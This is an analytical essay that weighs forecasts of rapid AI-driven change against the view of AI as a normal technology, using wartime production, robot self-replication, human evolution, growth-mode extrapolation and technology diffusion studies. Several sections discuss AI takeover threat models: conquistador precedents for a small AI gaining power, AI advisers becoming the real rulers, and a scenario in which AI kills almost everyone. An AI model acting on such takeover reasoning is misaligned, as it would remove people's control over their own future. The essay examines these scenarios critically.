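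Whether governments would use their emergency powers again is a political question. Rodriguez told Kokotajlo that companies do not currently do everything physically possible to get more computing power, because it would not be profitable. Kokotajlo replied that a country that held back while its rival built an army of robots would lose wars, and that leaders with superintelligent advisers would understand this. In any case, he said, investors who had already made a fortune from AI would be eager to pay for the robots. He also said that the computing power AI companies use for training has grown about threefold a year in peacetime. That is as fast as aircraft output grew in 1941, although some of the growth comes from better chips and from companies devoting more of their chips to training, rather than from making more chips.

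The robot designs are further behind. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the machines could do little useful work. A superintelligence might improve the software overnight and design a better body soon afterwards, but someone would still have to test that body. Wartime aircraft needed three to five years, which suggests how long this can take with human engineers. Rapid improvement would also bring back Ford's problem. If the AI designs a better robot every month, the factory must either keep making an outdated one or keep stopping to change the line.

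A shortage of parts would also slow production. Humanoid robots need precise gearboxes, called reducers, at their joints. If robot makers bought the world's entire current output of the scarcest kinds, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise the supply of reducers 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Building or converting a factory takes less time. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. At five times the speed, a conversion like Louisville's would take seven to nine weeks.

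Denain and Rivière also compared growth before and after sudden surges in demand, including several from the Second World War. Annual growth in American fighter plane output went from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Synthetic rubber, which the United States had hardly produced before the war, took four years to become a real industry even with massive government funding. Taking parts and factories into account, they conclude that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate assumes that human managers and workers run everything, so it is the baseline that the AI in Kokotajlo's scenario would have to improve on.

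In *AI 2027*, the world makes a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about a year after superintelligence arrives. How hard that would be depends on what counts as a robot, because the total covers many kinds and the world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. If all the robots were humanoids, output would have to rise 60-fold from the level in Denain and Rivière's example, in which the world makes about 200,000 humanoids in 2027, or 17,000 a month. American aircraft output rose about 44-fold in five years of wartime expansion. If AI could compress those five years into one, a similar expansion would account for most of the 60-fold increase. At the original wartime pace, output would roughly triple in the first year.

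Dating the American effort from Pearl Harbor also makes it look faster than it was. The country was producing thousands of bombers within a year or two of the attack, but its factories had been taking large orders since 1940. The equivalent for robots would be for governments and companies to order reducers and build plants now, before anyone has a robot worth mass-producing. If they wait for superintelligence, their position will be more like that of the United States in May 1940, when deliveries were about to fall far behind schedule.

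### When robots build robots

Wartime factories relied on human workers, but a factory that makes capable robots would produce workers that could help to build the next factory. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the resulting growth an "industrial explosion". Its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases in their podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* In the first, AI directs human workers, and this is the only phase for which the Second World War is a precedent. In the second, robots and factories reproduce themselves without human labour. In the third, machines build things atom by atom.

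Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for a self-reinforcing loop stronger in physical industry than in software. The basic economics are simple. Suppose that output *Y* depends on capital *K* (machines and buildings) and labour *L*, and that doubling both doubles output:

*F*(2*K*, 2*L*) = 2*F*(*K*, *L*)

Today people can double the number of machines in a few years but not the number of workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If robots do the work, factories can produce both capital and labor, and the economy can keep doubling without any new discoveries. AI that improves software, by contrast, needs a steady supply of new ideas, which may get harder to find. The remaining questions are how long a complete set of robots, factories, mines and power plants takes to copy itself, and when natural resources run short.

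Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. Kokotajlo points out that grass doubles in a few weeks with only sun and water, and algae in hours, so such rates are physically possible. This is a reasonable argument about what is eventually possible, but it does not establish when it would happen. *AI 2027* compares predicting the date to asking the inventors of the steam engine when a car factory would be able to produce its own weight in cars.

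The scenario's own calculation uses such a factory, Tesla's Shanghai plant, which makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The plant probably weighs less than a million tons, which the forecasters take as a hint that a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself in under a year. But the plant assembles cars largely from steel, batteries and components that other companies make. A fair comparison would include the weight of the steel mills, battery plants, mines and power stations that supply it, and the time needed to build them. The reproduction time could then be considerably longer than a year.

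In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, debate when AI and its machines could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that they could do this within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

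Cotra thinks software limits humanoid robots more than hardware does, so better AI could make existing designs useful. Lee is more worried about hands, energy use and repairs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, however clever it is. He expects that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots will take ten to twenty years. Six years ago he thought one company's small delivery robots would soon be everywhere, because they already worked well. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

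The wartime record is weak evidence against Lee's worry about repairs. The government needed planes and ships to last only until the end of the war, and it accepted ones with flaws. A robot economy that has to grow by its own labour needs machines that last long enough to build more than their own replacements.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers each know the quirks of a particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on such work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do a new task badly at first and learn by trial and error. Ford's experience with the B-24 fits both views. Ford was a very capable company and had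 the drawings, but it still needed help from people who had built aircraft. About three years after breaking ground, it was building more B-24s than they were.

Lee and Cotra come closest to agreeing on Kokotajlo's first phase. Lee accepts that AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because mines, forests and telephone lines are spread all over the world. Cotra thinks thousands of people alongside millions of robots might be enough. If Lee is right, AI could direct a wartime-style expansion fairly soon but would still need human workers for a long time.

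### Ukraine's drones

Kokotajlo's second example is Ukrainian drone production. He told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine makes several million drones a year and guessed that it had made a few hundred a year when Russia invaded in 2022. Published estimates for 2022 are more often a few thousand, and those for 2023 range from about 300,000 to 800,000. Ukrainian officials put the 2024 total at around 2.2 million, and the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, the most common type, in 2025. These figures mix production with planned purchases, and outsiders cannot check them well in wartime. But even the lowest plausible growth rate is far higher than that of American aircraft production in the 1940s.

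An FPV drone is much simpler than a bomber. It can cost a few hundred dollars, and most of its parts come from an electronics industry, much of it in China, that already made them in large numbers. Denain and Rivière note that production began in artisans' workshops, without conventional factories, and later passed 2 million drones a year. They also calculate that annual growth in world output of FPV drones rose only from 1.11-fold before the war to 1.32-fold after it began. Ukraine's output grew much faster, perhaps because it started from almost nothing.

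The case shows how fast people can assemble a product when the parts are already on sale. Manufacturers might build simple wheeled robots and delivery drones similarly fast, but probably not humanoids, at least until the supply of reducers grows.

War also sped up the testing. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a programme called "Test in Ukraine", in which foreign companies try out their weapons at the front. The head of the government-backed organisation that runs it says the companies get feedback almost instantly and don't have to wait months for permits. An army at war may accept failures that no city would accept from self-driving cars. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, points out that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the consequences of those failures.

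### The military exception

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need deeper study than they could give it. Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, appreciates their honesty but thinks the omission undermines their conclusions about arms races, in which the military is central. The American military depends on civilian companies such as OpenAI and Google for AI, rather than on traditional weapons makers. He therefore expects military considerations to stop the government from controlling the civilian industry even when control would otherwise be wise.

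If the same models serve both the Pentagon and everyone else, a policy made for the Pentagon affects everyone else too, and a full analysis of civilian AI has to include military use. This is a stronger claim than that armies will adopt AI quickly. When Alexander wrote, the Defense Department had just signed contracts worth up to $800 million with four AI companies, earlier than the late 2026 date forecast in *AI 2027*.

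Sullivan agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about ordinary businesses but argues that the pressures they describe as slowing adoption are weak in the military, or even speed it up. A hospital that adopts a bad tool may be sued, whereas taxpayers cover the cost of a failed weapon and secrecy often hides the failure. The Pentagon's approach is nearly the opposite of the caution that Narayanan and Kapoor found in courts and hospitals. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon declares that "speed wins" and calls for a review of funding for exercises and experiments that do not make meaningful use of AI.

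Most of Sullivan's evidence concerns software, which an army can adopt without building anything. Alexander concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where it requires building robots and refitting factories, though he does not think they are insurmountable. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still expect civilian firms to take decades to adopt AI. But the robot factories Kokotajlo describes depend on governments treating AI as a matter of national survival, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not said how long they think change would take in that case.

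## The rise of humans among other species

The forecasters also appeal to the rise of humans among other species. Over a few million years, one line of African apes evolved larger brains, and its descendants now determine what happens to almost every other large animal. This happened without anyone deciding to adopt anything, unlike the spread of electric motors, chatbots and robots, which people make and then decide how to use. If advanced AI is a new kind of mind, its arrival may resemble the rise of humans more than the arrival of a tool, and the speed at which hospitals and factories reorganise would matter much less.

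### What the analogy carries over

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that humans owe their dominant position to a modest advantage in general intelligence. This advantage let them develop language, technology and complex societies, and it compounded because each generation built on the work of the last. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom argued that our fate could come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. He was concerned with the earlier species' loss of control, not with when it would happen. He also noted that we have the advantage of building the machine ourselves.

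Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for over two decades, uses the same event to estimate how much a better brain helps. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) notes that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Over that range, at least, improvements to the brain did not become drastically harder to find or less useful. Yudkowsky infers that a self-improving AI might not soon face diminishing returns either.

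Scott Alexander's comparison of Mozart with a tree shrew is about the size of the gap between two minds, whereas *AI 2027* addresses control directly. In the darker of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone and later keeps bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves".

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a version of the analogy that involves no catastrophe. It discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI, and compares such systems to a human-like form of life, of a kind people have not dealt with since the Neanderthals died out. The post assumes that these systems would be about as safe as humans, and concludes only that "normal" is the wrong word for them.

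None of these comparisons provides a speed. Human evolution took millions of years, and nobody expects AI to take that long.

### Brain size and the long wait for farming

A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres, compared with about 400 for a chimpanzee. Bigger animals tend to have bigger brains, so biologists also use the encephalization quotient, which divides a species' brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives a quotient of 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins, up to 4.8 for monkeys and 0.5 for oxen.

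A dolphin has about 70% of the human encephalization quotient, but far less than 70% of human power. Forecasters can take this as a sign that a small lead in intelligence brings a large gain in power once a species passes some threshold, but dolphins also lack hands and cannot light fires, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of intelligence. Our ancestors' bodies also changed in ways beyond the brain. DeLong (2025) discusses a comparison by Doug Jones in which humans use more energy than other great apes, after adjusting for body mass, and carry more fat, partly to feed infants.

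The timing is harder to fit to the analogy. The oldest fossils that many researchers assign to our species, from Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and come from people whose brains were already about as large as ours. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, so for about 96% of the time since those people lived, everyone hunted and gathered.

Discover's *What Is the Difference Between Early Modern Humans and Ancient Humans?* describes thousands of generations without change before people began to behave like us 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. Project Syndicate's *Did Humans Invent Modernity?* describes a more uneven process. People made shell beads 75,000 years ago, but most sites of that age have none, and pictures of animals appear tens of thousands of years later, at different times in different regions. Archaeologists have since dated a painting on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi to at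 least 51,000 years ago, so some of the apparent delay may reflect gaps in what they had found.

Before anyone farmed, hunter-gatherers had reached Australia and the Americas and had probably helped wipe out many of the largest animals there. But most of this happened in the last fifth of the pre-farming period. A large brain was not enough to make humans dominant quickly, and whatever else they needed took a very long time to acquire.

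The replacement of the Neanderthals looks like a closer match for AI because it involved two kinds of human. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Fortune (2023) reports that ancient DNA is changing the long-held view that they died out because we were "better versions". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the geneticist David Reich proposed that Neanderthals were essentially modern humans whose genes had been swamped by those of archaic humans. In his account, a small population near the Caucasus invented a new stone technology about 300,000 years ago and spread out. Some of its descendants mixed with archaic humans in Europe and became Neanderthals, while others mixed with archaic humans in Africa and became us.

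If Reich is right, the two groups shared a cultural ancestry, and it is hard to say that the more intelligent one won. The group that won did not need a large advantage. If it grew 2% more per generation than the other, its relative size would increase about fiftyfold in 200 generations, or 5,000 years. This suggests that a slightly more successful population can replace another without planning to, but the process was slow and may have had little to do with intelligence.

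### Henrich's explanation

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains the long wait before humans' rise by arguing that humans are powerful mainly because they learn from one another. Useful knowledge accumulates over generations until it exceeds what any individual could work out alone. Genes and culture evolved together, and better tools and cooked food allowed larger brains to evolve, but in his account culture contributed most to human power.

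One of his sources is a 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better on social tasks, especially learning a solution by watching someone else. The experiment suggests which abilities develop first, but it does not show that human adults reason only as well as chimpanzees, because the children were only two.

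Henrich also describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that was also eaten by the Yandruwandha people. The Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that removed a toxin, but the explorers did not know all the steps. They ate plenty but grew weaker, and both died. Their intelligence could not replace a preparation method that other people had developed over many generations.

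Population size matters in this theory because larger groups have more ideas and more skilled people to learn from. Henrich's best-known example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He argues that its few thousand inhabitants gradually lost skills such as making bone tools. Some archaeologists dispute this and think the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed.

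Similarly, Changizi suggests in *Bursting the Bubble of Human Intelligence* that people may overrate their innate intelligence because they overlook cultural evolution, and DeLong asks whether the smartphone is the latest chapter in a very long history of "collective superintelligent cognition".

This account of human history supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If humans became powerful through accumulated knowledge and institutions, then a highly intelligent newcomer would not automatically gain power over them, just as Burke and Wills did not gain power over the Australian interior. Humans already own the libraries, laboratories and companies, and AI is one more product of their culture.

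The forecasters can use the same theory, because AI systems may be better at culture than humans. A language model starts with much of what people have written. When one copy learns something, its developers can in principle give the improvement to every other copy, whereas each human child has to start again. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder in March 2027. If population size and ease of copying set the pace of cultural progress, a society of such copies could progress very quickly.

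That argument is strongest where AI can check ideas on a computer. The Yandruwandha learned to prepare nardoo by eating it, and copying could not have replaced those trials. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, and that privacy concerns may stop AI companies from pooling what their systems learn in different places. These obstacles would slow an AI culture, but probably not to a human pace, since copies of one company's AI can still share what they learn.

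### Hanson's growth modes

The species analogy lacks an estimate of speed, which the economist Robin Hanson provides. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of the world's total output over two million years. For most of that time, the estimates are little more than guesses about how many people were alive. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth described the data well, with output doubling every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry.

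One can project a fourth mode by assuming that the next jump will be about as large as one of the last two:

- From hunting to farming, growth sped up by a factor of 224,000 ÷ 909 ≈ 246.
- From farming to industry, it sped up by a factor of 909 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 144.
- In the next mode, output would double every 6.3 years ÷ 246 ≈ 9 days, or every 6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 16 days.

Bostrom repeats the calculation in *Superintelligence* and gets about two weeks. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

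The projection is very sensitive to the doubling time used for the industrial economy. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson later used about 15 years, and *AI 2027* uses about 20. A longer doubling time affects the projection in two ways, because it lowers the starting growth rate and makes the last jump in growth look smaller.

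| Doubling time under industry | Jump from farming to industry | Projected doubling time of the next mode |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 144-fold | 9 to 16 days |
| 15 years | 61-fold | 3 weeks to 3 months |
| 20 years | 45-fold | 1 to 5 months |

All of these are faster than the robot economy in *AI 2027*, which doubles in about a year. Cutting the doubling time from 20 years to one would be a smaller jump than either of the earlier ones.

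In the same series, the shift from hunting to farming took several thousand years, and the shift from farming to industry took two or three centuries. Each took much less time than the older economy needed to double. This pattern suggests that the next transition might take less than 15 or 20 years once it begins. That is faster than "decades", but the pattern does not show when the transition will begin, or whether there will be one.

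Hanson has only two jumps to extrapolate from. Almost any curve could fit two points, and the first depends on population figures for a period before anyone took counts. The data also don't require separate growth modes. The economist Michael Kremer had earlier described much the same history with a model in which a larger population produces more ideas, which support a still larger population, so that growth speeds up smoothly. This simple model did not predict the slowdown in population growth after the 1960s. Hanson's curves are a good reason not to assume that today's growth rate is permanent, but they are a poor basis for predicting a doubling time in weeks.

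The growth figures also do not measure the effect of a new kind of mind. Human brains did not get larger between the first farms and the first steam engines, yet growth sped up enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept all the figures and attribute the jumps to technology and institutions. Hanson also disagrees with Yudkowsky about control. In a 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, while Hanson expected gains to spread through the whole economy, as they had after farming and industry.

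### Who has the power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They reject the usual picture of mice, chimpanzees, humans and AI as points on one scale of intelligence, because they do not think anyone can define such a scale. More importantly, they think the relevant property is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Technology has given humans far more power than they had 20,000 years ago, though their biology is roughly the same.

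The argument that AI is a normal technology holds that AI adds to human power, as earlier technologies did. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes its conclusion that it isn't useful to describe AI as smarter than humans who have AI's help. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* complains that Alexander missed this premise when he argued that evolution on the African savanna was unlikely to have given humans the best possible forecasting ability. The guide denies ever supposing that a time-travelling savanna-dweller could predict elections. It says that human ability comes from mastering tools and that better AI will raise it.

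Alexander's answer for the AI Futures Project mainly addresses the claim about definitions. He cites a tongue-in-cheek 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the same kind of argument to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Size can mean height, weight or volume, so whether a long thin snake is larger than a person depends on the definition, but a jumbo jet is larger than a human on any sensible definition. Similarly, he says, it makes sense to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, even if it may be meaningless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

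This reply convincingly answers the point about measurement but does not settle the one about power. Mozart's genius gave him little power, even over his employer, the Archbishop of Salzburg, whose steward is said to have ended his service in 1781 with a kick. Humans have power over tree shrews because millions of people, most of them much less gifted than Mozart, built farms, roads and guns. Alexander's argument also requires that a large enough lead in intelligence lets its owner acquire that kind of power. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build part of this claim into their definition of intelligence. Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, explains that they divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, and anything that steers the world well already has power.

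In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes an objection similar to the one about Mozart, that the most powerful people are not the smartest. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this results from how human abilities are distributed. Large collective goals require planning, social influence and physical control, and different people supply each of these, so power goes to whoever can direct the others. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI would not have to divide the work between individuals with different aims. The reply is reasonable, provided the copies share an aim and have some means of acting in the world.

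*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the other half of the argument, arguing that humans with AI can never fall behind AI alone if every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human team. For example, after losing to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which a human and a computer played as partners, and for years maintained that such teams beat the best computers. By around 2013, according to the critic, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player can now do little better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed and expect few important real-world tasks to be like chess.

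A person who always defers to an AI could still be in control, as a taxi passenger is when she chooses the destination and can get out. Control depends on whether people can still refuse the AI's advice, which in turn depends on how well they understand it and how much they would lose by ignoring it. Humans now have this choice, which gorillas never had. The species analogy relies on the assumption that humans will lose it, with no explanation of how.

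Some writers take human origins as evidence that intelligence cannot go far beyond the human level. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that human intelligence came from a single evolutionary break, the arrival of language, and that intelligence has a ceiling because natural selection cannot detect further gains. Even if that is true of evolution, engineers can select for abilities that natural selection ignores. Alexander compares confidence in a human ceiling to seeing that the fastest person runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster. One of his readers replied that most of his examples, such as athletes and geniuses, do improve by smaller and smaller amounts. The reader suggested that Alexander instead show that AI depends on something with a much higher limit, such as the number of transistors that fit in a building.

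### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Five years before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued against the view that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes three campaigns in which a few Europeans quickly gained power over much larger societies.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage in his own palace and for a time ruled the capital through him. By the final assault in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and governed through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese troops, seized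 ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only a modest lead in technology and cunning can occasionally conquer a large region, even if it knows little about the place at first and its members fight among themselves. He thinks the conquerors' cunning came from experience, since the Spanish and Portuguese had been seizing islands and ports for generations. He suggests that an AI with a similar advantage over its opponents would not need miraculous weapons.

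Readers objected mainly that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including many Aztec leaders. Pizarro arrived during a civil war that followed an epidemic. Kokotajlo first added the caveat that such conquests happen in times of "chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories of the period. He held the same view that summer in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague. But Afonso had superior ships and wanted ports rather than whole empires, so his success does not show that Cortés could have conquered Mexico without smallpox.

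The small number of Spaniards is also misleading, because they made up about 1% of the army that took the Aztec capital. One could equally describe the city's fall as a local uprising with Spanish help. Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were crucial and credits Spanish diplomacy with winning them over. This reliance on people who expected to gain from the newcomers makes the conquest less like one species displacing another.

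He denies that he picked only successful cases, and says he predicted a third case before he found Afonso. But other expeditions in the period failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, later led about 300 men inland from Florida, and only four members of his expedition got back to Spanish territory. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513 and never closed the Red Sea to his rivals. These failures make it much harder to say how likely such a conquest is, though they do not refute the claim that one is occasionally possible.

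Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' advantage to experience, and he admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world. He suggests that greater intelligence might serve instead. That may be true, but the conquests provide no evidence for it, because all the people involved were equally intelligent.

They are more relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will stay in charge by using AI as a tool. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers. Nobody in that story sets out to hand power to a machine, and the winning side starts out using AI as a tool. The Aztec emperor Moctezuma still gave orders as Cortés's prisoner, and many of his subjects obeyed them for months.

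## Whether the slow cases are typical

The precedents so far come from people arguing about AI, who had reasons to pick them. Collections of technologies that researchers compiled for other purposes offer a fairer test of whether the slow cases are typical. Economists built one on how long inventions take to reach different countries, mainly to explain why some countries are rich. A second collection, on sudden jumps in performance, is less independent because AI researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, assembled it. But that work began in 2015, ten years before *AI 2027*.

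### How long inventions take to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships to the internet. They define a country's adoption lag as the time between the invention of a technology and its adoption there. Records of the first steamship or telephone in a country are often missing, so they infer the date from the way use grew afterwards. In simplified form, the curve they fit is:

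*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year *t*, such as tons of shipping, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the lag. The last term makes use grow steeply just after a technology arrives and more gently later. If shipping is still growing steeply in one country when it has levelled off in another, the first country probably started later. (The full version also adjusts for income.)

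Comin and Hobijn date steam and motor ships from an American patent of 1788. Their method puts adoption in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years. Across all the technologies, the average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45 years.

Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average is close to the forty years that American factories took to get large gains from electricity, but the resemblance is a coincidence. They measure how long a technology took to reach a country at all, and their average includes many poor countries that waited much longer than the United States. It therefore doesn't measure the normal delay before a technology produces large gains.

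Two later papers extend the method. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) cover 25 technologies and find an average lag of 42 years. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo add mobile networks and clean energy and find an average of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag, Comin and Mestieri | Average lag, Fink and colleagues |
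|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | | 2 |

Electricity's lag was fairly ordinary for its time. It was the fourth-longest among the ten technologies in Comin and Mestieri's list that date from between 1876 and 1912, whose lags range from 26 years for passenger aviation to 57 for tractors. On this measure, Narayanan and Kapoor did not pick an exceptionally slow case, but they did pick one from a slow period. None of the seven technologies in the list that date from 1950 or later had an average lag above 19 years.

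Comin and Hobijn found that for every ten years later a technology was invented, it took 4.3 fewer years on average to reach a country. This trend had held for two centuries, starting long before digital technology. They point out that it can't continue forever. Extended from the 14-year lag for personal computers, it would bring the lag to zero for anything invented after about 2005.

Solar power and electric cars do not fit the trend, partly because they need factories, equipment and infrastructure, as robots would, and partly because of the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype, but they date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway. Counting from the date when customers can first buy a technology makes its spread look faster. The lag for generative AI would be very short if counted from the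 release of ChatGPT, but more than sixty years if counted from the first neural networks of the 1950s.

### Having a technology and using it

Comin and Mestieri also estimate how intensively each country uses a technology once it has arrived. A longer lag moves a country's curve to the right, while less intensive use moves it down. On average, non-Western countries used the technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones. Across the 25 technologies, arrival times in rich and poor countries converged over two centuries, but intensity of use diverged. Together, these changes account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. In the twentieth century, intensity was responsible for the divergence in income.

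This is good support for Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion. Inventions have arrived faster and faster, but poorer countries' use of them has not improved to match, so a country can get a technology quickly and still wait a long time for its benefits. However, Comin and Mestieri measure each country's intensity of use against the Western average and treat it as fixed, so their figures do not show how many years firms in a rich country take to go from light to heavy use, which is what the two camps disagree about.

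Fink and colleagues report that the pattern has reversed for mobile networks, with developing economies at 135% of the advanced economies' intensity for 4G. But they measure how many people a network covers, including people who do not own a phone, so this is better evidence about access than about use.

People often assume that adoption of a new technology follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that this holds for the share of people who have adopted a technology, but not for measures that include how much they use it. So even if the number of AI users levels off, total hours of use may not.

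### The search for sudden jumps

The research project AI Impacts looked for technologies that had improved abruptly in the past, to learn whether AI might do the same. It asked the public for examples, and Discover reported that it offered $50 to $500 for strong ones. The researchers then extrapolated the earlier trend in a measure of performance and calculated how many years ahead of that trend the new technology was. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it clearly departed from the past trend.

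*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and describes ten events confirmed to have caused large, robust jumps. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

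Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. The researchers chose trends that they thought might contain jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are across technologies. Jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that tracked a product's overall performance had a large jump. Neither did the study's two AI trends, which were the ratings of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition around the time of AlexNet, a 2012 neural network.

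These results count against an overnight leap in AI, but that is not quite what *AI 2027* predicts. Even when its fictional company is making progress 50 times as fast as usual, a century of ordinary progress would take it two years. This is a change in the rate of growth, and Grace found such changes fairly common, with a relatively sharp one in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material was a superconductor had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after a jump in 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the link between sharp changes and jumps as a quick observation that needs checking, and it is also affected by how the trends were selected.

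AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from a low base rate for large jumps and then considers reasons AI might be an exception. One of these is the rise of humans among other apes, so the forecasters' species analogy is here an argument for setting the base rate aside.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a much higher rate of jumps, since the study concerns technologies' capabilities and their forecast concerns how people use them. Several of the ten events changed little at first. For example, the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cable.

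### Forgotten failures and famous inventions

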